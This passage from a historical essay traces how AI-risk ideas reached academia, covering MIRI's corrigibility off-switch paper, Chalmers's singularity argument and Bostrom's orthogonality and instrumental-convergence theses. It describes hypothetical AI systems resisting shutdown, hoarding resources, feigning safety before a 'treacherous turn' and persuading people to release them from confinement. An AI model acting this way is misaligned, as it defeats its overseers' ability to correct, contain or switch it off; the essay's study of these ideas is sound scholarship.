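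He advised newcomers to start with established but less prestigious journals. Once it had a publishing record, the institute could move to the major journals for its subject, such as *Minds and Machines*, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*. After a couple of successes, it might try the *Journal of Philosophy* or *Noûs*, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

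Yudkowsky was unenthusiastic. He had looked at a leading paper on informed desire, by the philosopher David Sobel, and given up after a couple of pages. He wanted to reach the general public and capable AI researchers, and saw no point in reaching them through philosophers. Muehlhauser replied that those AI researchers read the journals he had listed. Yudkowsky also said that only he and his colleague Carl Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with a book.

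When another reader asked what Yudkowsky's theory added to existing ones, Muehlhauser couldn't say whether it overcame the standard objections. He admitted that he had tried to read the paper several times and given up in confusion. This is the strongest evidence for Muehlhauser's position, because a busy professor was unlikely to persist with a paper that a sympathetic reader with his background in philosophy couldn't follow.

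Soon afterwards he listed the arguments on the other side, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*:

- Work posted on websites seemed to get more attention and do more good than work in journals.
- Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise.
- Journals disliked novelty, and reviewers were biased.
- It was easier to influence academics who already had the necessary standing, as Shulman was doing.

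Readers pointed out that the first point was no reason to avoid journals, since Bostrom both posted his papers online and published them in journals. One added that review usually improves a paper and stops its author from misrepresenting earlier work. Others cited Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers that he only posted online, though he was already a respected mathematician and specialists could check his proof. In the institute's defense, a reader reported that a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers, which has a leading philosophy department, listed *Creating Friendly AI* as one of its three inspirations, alongside works by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls.

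Secrecy was another reason for the lack of papers. Yudkowsky and three collaborators worked on technical problems between 2005 and 2007 but published almost none of that work, partly because they feared speeding up AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The institute was mostly responsible for the rest of the shortfall. By March 2012, under Muehlhauser, it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than it had in its entire history.

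### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results. In May 2012, he explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend donating to the institute. He saw few achievements that an outsider could judge and few endorsements from distinguished experts.

He also disagreed with the institute about AI. He thought a machine designed to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely dangerous even if its designers were careful, because a small error could be fatal. He preferred what he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A far more capable AI might give advice in the same way without ever acting on its own.

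Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the organisation, which had only recently written its first strategic plan and set up its first donor database. Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying that a driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody could check a plan too complicated for any human to have devised. He added that a program searching for the most effective advice would also have to predict how people would react to that advice, which brings back the problem of what the program's goal is. His reply shows that advice from a superintelligence could be dangerous, but not that a tool would be as dangerous as a machine that acts on its own. Karnofsky later took the subject much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, the funder he went on to lead, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

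### From mathematics to public warning

The institute sold the Summit and the Singularity name in December 2012, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next month, and narrowed its work to the mathematics of reliable reasoning and decision-making. In 2018 it went back to keeping much of its research private by default.

MIRI changed direction again in 2023, after large language models had spread. It had concluded that further AI development would probably lead to human extinction, and it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, whereas in 2001 Yudkowsky had put a minus sign beside "Regulation" in his table of contents. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for this halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general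 readers.

### "Corrigibility" and what academics took up

"Corrigibility", a short paper from the institute's mathematical period, may have been its most useful one for other researchers. Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and presented it at a workshop of AAAI's 2015 conference. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper examines the simplest case, a machine with an off switch, and what utility function would make it shut down on command.

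Take the chess robot again. Suppose normal play is worth 1,000 to it and shutting down after someone presses the button is worth 10. It does best to keep people away from the button. If its designers raise the reward for shutting down to 2,000, it does best to press the button itself. Armstrong had suggested making the two outcomes equal by adding a compensating amount *c* to the value of shutting down:

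*c* = (expected value of normal play if nobody presses the button) − (expected value of shutting down if somebody does)

In this example *c* is 990, and the robot gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to put an off switch on a second robot it builds to help with the chess. Soares and his co-authors wanted the machine to pass on the shutdown behaviour to anything it built, but none of the utility functions they examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

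Researchers outside MIRI took up its work on corrigibility, including Russell's group at Berkeley, which published its own analysis of an off switch a year after MIRI's paper. The problem suited them because it was small and precise, and the paper used the standard language of decision theory. Omohundro's idea of basic AI drives also lasted, mostly under Bostrom's name for it, instrumental convergence. Bostrom discussed coherent extrapolated volition in his 2014 book, and it still appears in journals, but as a philosophical ideal rather than something engineers try to build. The term "Friendly AI" largely fell out of use. Muehlhauser had expected "machine ethics" to replace it, but most researchers now say "alignment" or "safety".

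The institute's work on decision theory took longest to reach a journal. It began with Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2009, which led to a workshop and a mailing list. In 2020 Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein published an article on the subject in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It was one of two journals that Muehlhauser had told his readers not to get their hopes up about.

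## What did David Chalmers's 2010 article argue, and what did it change?

David Chalmers was already a leading philosopher of mind when the Singularity Institute invited him to its 2009 Summit in New York. He directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University and was known for *The Conscious Mind*, which argues that a complete physical account of the brain would still leave consciousness unexplained. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) listed him as a headliner. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, wanted the event to cover "deeper philosophical issues".

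In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), Chalmers recalled that he started thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI lab, and first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. But he had published nothing on the subject, and he credited the Summit invitation with spurring him to think further.

Chalmers presented his ideas to several audiences before publishing them. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported his proposal to evolve AI inside a simulated world. After he spoke at the City University of New York a month later, a blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that "he reads too much science fiction". In May 2010 he lectured at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute was a co-host, according to the Oxford Martin School's notice. He announced the written version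 that spring in a message that Integral Options (2010) reposted, calling himself "still an amateur on these topics". The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it later that year as *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010).

### Why academics had stayed away

Chalmers thought it was a shame that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had ignored the idea. Good had been an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his article at the time. The discussion then moved to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers named a few exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson and Hofstadter. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might have put other academics off.

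This explanation fits the AAAI panel, whose organisers associated such talk with novelists and futurists, but it leaves out a simpler problem. Academics had very little in their own journals to respond to, as Muehlhauser complained a few months later. Chalmers acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times. He wanted to add rigour by setting out the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

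### The argument in steps

Chalmers used three terms for levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument, with the time limits he suggested, runs as follows:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI within centuries.
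2. If they do, AI+ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, with the same proviso.
4. So, without defeaters, there will be AI++ within centuries.

Chalmers chose long time limits so that he would not have to defend forecasts like Kurzweil's. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

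A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the argument trivially true. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others involve motivation. People might decide against building AI, governments might ban it, or an AI+ might realise that a more intelligent successor would not be in its interests.

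Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the thing most likely to prevent superintelligence. But when he discussed the argument with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to stop AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers, notably John Searle, hold that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, since a machine that acts superintelligently will change the world whether or not it has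 a mind.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but he noted that it isn't extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

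### Whether the gains keep up

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers have an intelligence of 1 and build a machine with an intelligence of 1.1, which designs the next machine, and so on. The table compares three possibilities. Chalmers used the halving gains in the middle column to illustrate how the thesis might fail.

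| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve: 10%, 5%, 2.5%… | Gains shrink more slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With steady gains of 10%, the machines pass 100 times human intelligence in the 49th generation. If the gains halve each time, no machine ever gets more than about 21% above its human designers. In the last column, intelligence grows without limit, but reaching 100 times the human level would take roughly 60 billion billion generations.

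If the first generation of machines takes two years and each machine works twice as fast as the one before, the next generation takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The laws of physics rule out an infinite series, but Chalmers thought they allowed machines to go well beyond the human level.

The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the steady 10% gains would look like a slow climb in equal steps. Chalmers acknowledged this and required only that the measure fit our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

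He also showed that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. Suppose that humans can build a better programmer than themselves, and that whenever one system is *r* times as good at programming as another, the best programmer it can build is at least *r* times as good as the best the other can build. If the first machine is δ times as good as the humans who made it, the *n*th will be at least δⁿ times as good as those humans. For this to matter much, programming ability would have to bring other abilities with it, such as doing science or waging war. Chalmers expected it to bring some of them but called this an open question.

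Chalmers argued only briefly for the proportionality thesis and relied heavily on a single example. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

### Values and confinement

Chalmers then asked how people could make a good outcome more likely. One option was a machine that answers questions but has no goals, much like the "tool" that Karnofsky later proposed. Chalmers thought this might be a useful first step but would not last, because somebody would eventually build a machine with goals.

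He therefore concentrated on what such machines would value. Simulated or enhanced human brains would probably start with human values, whose faults we at least understand. Designers could write goals directly into a conventional program, but with a system that learns, they could only reward the behaviour they wanted and hope that the right values resulted. If a machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, Chalmers did not expect humans to survive in the long run. He regarded Yudkowsky's hope of proving a machine friendly as an ideal to aim for, but doubted that the first advanced AI would come with such a proof.

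In this part of the article, Chalmers connected AI risk to an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that reason requires morality. If Kant was right, a superintelligence might also be supremely moral. The Singularity Institute's original plan to build AI quickly had depended on a similar hope. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

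He also considered confining early systems to a virtual world, where people could study them before giving them access to the real one. He concluded that a "leakproof" version was impossible, because even observing the machine lets information out, and a superintelligence could persuade people to release it, as Vinge had argued. Less capable machines would be easier to contain, especially if they knew little about us, so he advised against talking to them or giving them information about people. AI developers have since done the opposite with large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing.

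The last third of the article is about uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer) and whether the person would survive it. Chalmers saw uploading as a way for people to keep up with the machines.

### Twenty-six commentaries

In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalled that the symposium on the article began at a party at the end of a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue of the journal. They received enough commentaries to fill two issues. By Chalmers's count, nine of the contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. About fifteen of the 26 articles supported the idea of a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, and about ten were sceptical.

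The symposium was not a fair sample of academic opinion. Kurzweil, Hanson, Ben Goertzel and Jürgen Schmidhuber had all been on the programme of the same 2009 Summit, and Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author, worked at the Singularity Institute. But it also included well-known sceptics of the argument from outside this circle, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield.

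The AI researcher Drew McDermott disputed the step to AI++. He argued that if each improvement is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit, as in the middle column of the table. Chalmers replied that his own argument rules this out because it requires every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that real machines would keep improving by that much.

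McDermott also objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that he needed an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, after which more intelligent machines would find new methods. He added that even if McDermott was right about the limits of intelligence, speed could make up for much of the shortfall. His example was a machine that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which would far exceed human abilities.

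In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) focused more on Chalmers than on the singularity. He praised the article's clarity and read it as "a mystery story of sorts". The puzzle for him was how Chalmers could believe that a computer might be conscious and yet deny that physical facts fully explain consciousness. Chalmers replied that these are separate questions, and that his views on consciousness played only a small part in the article.

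Dennett's one specific objection to the main argument was that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter a great deal. Dennett remained unconvinced, and wrote in his answer to Edge's 2015 annual question that the singularity had "the earmarks of an urban legend".

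Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture was developing too, so he argued that humanity might reach superintelligence without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers pointed out that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse.

McDermott and Dennett both thought other problems deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

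Only three of the articles dealt mainly with how to handle a singularity. Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would stop anyone from building a more advanced one until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted it would be ready in time, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably build a more intelligent machine first. Hanson suggested binding machines with legal contracts, but Chalmers questioned why a machine much more powerful than humans would obey human law.

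Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote the third article, on keeping an AI confined. He connected this to the "confinement problem", which computer security researchers had studied since 1973. Most of the symposium had no such link to an established technical field.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the whole argument might depend on it.

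### Thorstad's critique

A philosopher took up that question twelve years later. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines might approach the human level. He doubted only that their intelligence could keep growing fast enough to go far beyond it. He thought this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and gave four further reasons for doubt:

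- **Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into the work.
- **One slow part can hold up the rest.** If nine-tenths of a computation becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
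- **Physical resources are limited.** Chips need energy, materials and factories, and their transistors are already approaching the size of atoms.
- **More computing power brings smaller gains in performance.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

Thorstad also warned against projecting rapid growth indefinitely. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed.

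His most damaging objection is to Chalmers's evidence. He argues that the Turing example shows at best that gains were large at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but did not design computers.

The evidence on performance is less convincing, at least for chess. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and whether progress looks slow depends on the scale, as Chalmers had warned. Falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion either. Machines that do research add to the research effort, so the outcome depends on whether that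 effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad noted that many proponents of an intelligence explosion already build diminishing productivity into their models.

Thorstad's critique counts more against people who expect superintelligence within days or weeks of human-level AI than against Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step. But it does show that Chalmers stated the proportionality thesis clearly and gave little reason to believe it. Thorstad argued that without an intelligence explosion, anyone who predicts human extinction has to explain how less powerful machines could cause it. He did not conclude that AI is safe. Chalmers still writes on his web page *papers on AI and computation* that the argument "holds up pretty well".

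### The article's influence

Thorstad's account of why he wrote his critique is good evidence that Chalmers helped give the singularity hypothesis academic standing. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that people kept asking him to respond to forum posts and chat messages, which did not meet his standard for a response. Around 2021, he looked for an argument about extreme AI risk with enough academic standing to answer. He chose the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had both defended it, although he thought it was already losing popularity.

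The effect on other academics began much earlier. In November 2010, *Motivation (David Chalmers)*, by the editors of Singularity Hypotheses, said that Chalmers's essay "clearly sets out the motivation" for the book of scholarly articles they were preparing. The editors quoted his complaint about academic neglect and hoped to help change that. By August 2026 the article had 427 citations, according to the Australian National University's research portal. That is a lot for a philosophy article, although the total includes work on uploading and consciousness as well as on the dangers of AI.

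Chalmers's reputation probably mattered as much as his reasoning. Good had already made the central argument and Yudkowsky had written about machine values at much greater length, but few philosophers had responded to either. The article therefore only partly supports the idea that better arguments made AI safety mainstream. Organised effort also contributed to the article, because the Singularity Institute had invited Chalmers to speak.

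The article also had limited reach because few machine-learning researchers read the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, a specialist journal. One of the article's two reprints in 2016 was in an anthology called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*. Chalmers's article gave engineers little to work on, since it contained no experiments and no precise technical problem like MIRI's off switch. Chalmers himself said it "had the least to say" about how to handle a singularity and what would follow from one.

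## How did Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute bring the subject into academic publishing?

Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, but Bostrom went to university and stayed in academia. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in his native Sweden, took further degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and by 2003 was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had become a futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then (Ough, 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). A small part of the money paid for Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute for three years.

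### What Oxford could offer

The institute had modest funding. It received £1.3 million from Martin's school between 2006 and 2012, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg was one of only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years.

But unlike the Singularity Institute, these few people had Oxford job titles, shared offices with the university's centre for practical ethics, and could apply for public research money. Their first big project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, which by Sandberg's account also let them pursue the questions they cared about more. Bostrom and Sandberg lodged with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time.

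Between November 2005 and July 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, while the Singularity Institute still had nothing in established journals. The comparison makes the Oxford institute look better than it should, because AI was not yet a core part of its research and its staff wrote some of the papers mainly to satisfy grants. Sandberg recalls that appointment panels included outside faculty, which limited whom the institute could hire. Still, its researchers learned to write for academic journals before they turned to AI.

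The institute also held academic conferences. Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. At its first conference on AI, in January 2011, Demis Hassabis presented for DeepMind, an AI company he had just co-founded, and Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. At another, in September 2013, Stuart Russell gave the keynote and Daniel Dennett took part. Unlike the Singularity Summits, these conferences weren't associated with transhumanism, at least by people who didn't know the organisers' history.

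### Bostrom's early papers

Bostrom began writing about these dangers before the institute existed. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In "Astronomical Waste", which the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published in 2003, he argued that a utilitarian should care about such risks above almost everything else.

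Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space sooner, even though he quoted an estimate that each century of delay loses 10⁴⁶ possible lives. If a civilisation could last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of its future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years. The calculation assumes that creating happy people matters as much as helping people who already exist, which many philosophers reject.

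Another paper from 2003 introduced Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short paper in *Nature* that put an upper limit on how often cosmic accidents destroy planets. It wasn't about AI, but it showed that a leading scientific journal would publish work on the end of the world if the method was sound.

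### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, presented the main reasons for fearing superintelligence as two theses. The article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, one of the journals Muehlhauser had recommended to his readers a year earlier. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who also organised AI conferences with the Oxford institute, edited the special issue containing it. Bostrom thanked three anonymous referees in the article.

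According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He allowed for some exceptions, such as that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

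His main reason was that a planner can search for the best plan whatever the goal is. A chess program could use the same search to lose as quickly as possible if someone reversed its scoring. A superintelligence might therefore want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought that people find this hard to believe because they imagine every mind as human, and human minds are all much alike. Even the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different, would look almost identical.

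A follower of Kant might object that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. Bostrom answered that the machine might never form moral beliefs, or might have some other desire strong enough to override them. He borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but Bostrom pointed out that the man could still be an excellent planner. The answer works partly because Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include wisdom, which is reasonable here because a machine could be dangerous without being wise.

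The thesis is less convincing when people use it to predict what will happen. Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the Oxford institute, argued in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that even if most possible designs have some property, the ones people choose may not. Most ways of putting an aeroplane's parts together would produce something that can't fly, but engineers don't choose among them at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticises advocates for sliding from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely.

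Defenders reply that the thesis was only ever about which designs are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes it this way, which leaves open what any researcher would want to build. On this reading, the thesis means only that we can't count on intelligence to bring goodness with it. To show that disaster is likely, one also has to argue that designers will often fail to give the machine the goal they intended. Bostrom said little about this in 2012, beyond suggesting that it is probably easier to build a machine whose goal is to calculate pi than one that values human welfare. The aeroplane comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because engineers learned which designs were safe partly from crashes, and Yudkowsky had warned that AI designers might not get a second attempt.

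### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis developed Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that most people file their tax returns, though they have no drive to do so, because not filing would get them into trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

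He discussed five such aims and, unlike many people who later repeated the argument, spent a good deal of space on exceptions.

| Aim | Why it usually helps | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working towards its goal | It can make copies of itself, so no single copy matters much |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will still pursue that goal | Others will only cooperate with it if it adopts a different goal |
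| More intelligence and knowledge | It makes better decisions | It can get good advice, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| More resources | It can do more of whatever it wants | Equally powerful rivals already hold them |

Bostrom gave the sea squirt as an example of an animal that can get by with less intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He joked that academics sometimes see something similar in colleagues who get tenure.

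A modest goal doesn't necessarily keep a machine's demands modest. Bostrom imagined one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to success and 0 to failure, and that after making them it is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. If each inspection finds and corrects nine-tenths of the remaining errors, its expected utility rises like this:

0.999 → 0.9999 → 0.99999 → …

The gains from each inspection shrink but never reach zero, so a machine with no better option would keep inspecting its paperclips and acquiring resources for more inspections. If it lost 0.0001 with every inspection, it would stop after one, because the first gains 0.0009 and the second only 0.00009. Bostrom made clear that his conclusion holds only if the machine can have extra resources without giving up anything it cares about. Designers could build in a penalty, but it would have to cover everything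 they didn't want the machine to use up.

Eric Drexler, an engineer already known for his work on nanotechnology when he joined the institute in 2011, questioned whether advanced AI needs goals of this kind. According to Sandberg's summary, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that there is often little need for a system that acts like an agent. People could get many of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of separate AI services, which would also be closer to how engineers and companies work. For example, a service that designs an engine part and then stops would have no obvious reason to resist its owner.

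But people may want agents anyway. A manager who has to approve and connect a hundred separate steps would save time by handing the whole job to one system, and a company that did so might beat a more cautious competitor. Drexler gave a good reason to think that the danger is avoidable, but whether people will avoid it depends on economics and politics.

### From the two theses to catastrophe

Together, the two theses lead to the following argument:

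1. A superintelligence could have a final goal that has nothing to do with human welfare.
2. Whatever that goal was, it would usually have reason to acquire resources and remove threats.
3. Humans are made of usable matter, and they might try to switch the machine off.
4. So if it was powerful enough, it could have reason to get rid of them.

The machine in this argument could turn against people without hating them. If its only goal is to calculate more digits of pi, it will cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produces more digits. Once it predicts that it can calculate more without them, Bostrom warned, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". He called this the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book. A dangerous machine and a safe one might behave identically while both are weak, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to test a machine before trusting it.

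The argument depends heavily on how powerful the machine is. Bostrom acknowledged that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to make it easy, or that faces rivals of similar strength. Many of his more extreme examples therefore involve a "singleton", his term for an agent with no serious rivals. The usual explanation of how a machine could get so far ahead is an intelligence explosion, which Chalmers had defended with little evidence. A reader could accept both theses and still think catastrophe unlikely if they expected designers to get the goal roughly right, or many AI systems to keep one another in check.

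### Edited volumes and special issues

Later in 2012, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book whose editors had cited Chalmers's article as their motivation. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter and Muehlhauser co-wrote another, which helped the Singularity Institute build the publishing record it had lacked. The editors printed short replies after many chapters, which made it harder for enthusiasts to discuss the subject only among themselves.

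They also reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report on the AAAI panel, with responses from two people who took superhuman AI more seriously than most of the panel had. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected AI's disappointments. He thought a breakthrough might come from neuroscience, mentioned deep learning as a promising result of such work, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might be a historic mistake. Vinge's response was surprisingly mild. He agreed with the panel that better tools for human collaboration were important, and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would take an interest in the singularity anyway, mostly for happy reasons.

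Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a second Oxford article in *Minds and Machines* that year, on "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted machine but could still be dangerous. In December the institute hosted a conference on the impacts of artificial general intelligence. In 2014 Müller edited a special issue on its risks for the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, with contributors including Omohundro, Armstrong, Yampolskiy and Goertzel. He argued in the introduction that even a fairly low probability of machines far surpassing humans was reason enough to think about it now. A book version, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2016. Müller and Bostrom also surveyed experts on when they expected human-level AI.

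These publications gave later authors respectable work to cite, but many of the contributors already knew each other from the Summits and the Oxford conferences. Editors often invite papers for special issues and edited books, so appearing in one is weaker evidence of academic acceptance than getting an unsolicited article past sceptical referees.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in general in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, and Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build their nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests working out how to tame an owl first, but the others go off to look for an egg.

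The book became a New York Times bestseller, which is rare for a university press book. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Reviewers in the general press were mostly respectful. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* found some of the language opaque but thought Bostrom had shown that society should start thinking about the risk.

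Philosophers disagreed about the book. Ough reports second-hand that Parfit considered it a "work of importance". John Searle reviewed it for *The New York Review of Books* and rejected its premise. He argued that computers have no consciousness and therefore no real beliefs, desires or motives, so they could not decide to destroy us. Chalmers had already set this objection aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour.

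Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, wrote a more practical review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that gains in intelligence would bring as much power as Bostrom assumed, and thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable morals. Davis proposed choosing some admirable dead people, whom the machine couldn't manipulate, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. This deals with the problem of describing morality, but according to the orthogonality thesis, a machine might understand the instruction perfectly and still pursue other goals.

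Most leading AI researchers remained unconvinced. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell was the most prominent exception. According to Sandberg, AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, which was one reason the institute's staff began publishing at AI conferences. In 2016, for example, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented a paper whose results reviewers could check without taking a view on Bostrom's paperclip scenario. It dealt with machines that learn by trial and error, which may learn to avoid interruptions if people keep interrupting them. Armstrong and Orseau showed that some standard learning methods don't have this problem and that others need only a small change.

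The book may also have partly worked against its purpose. Ough suggests that people like Altman might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, told him that much of its research was of low quality. She thought it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, when it should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce all of them.

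### A second base in Cambridge

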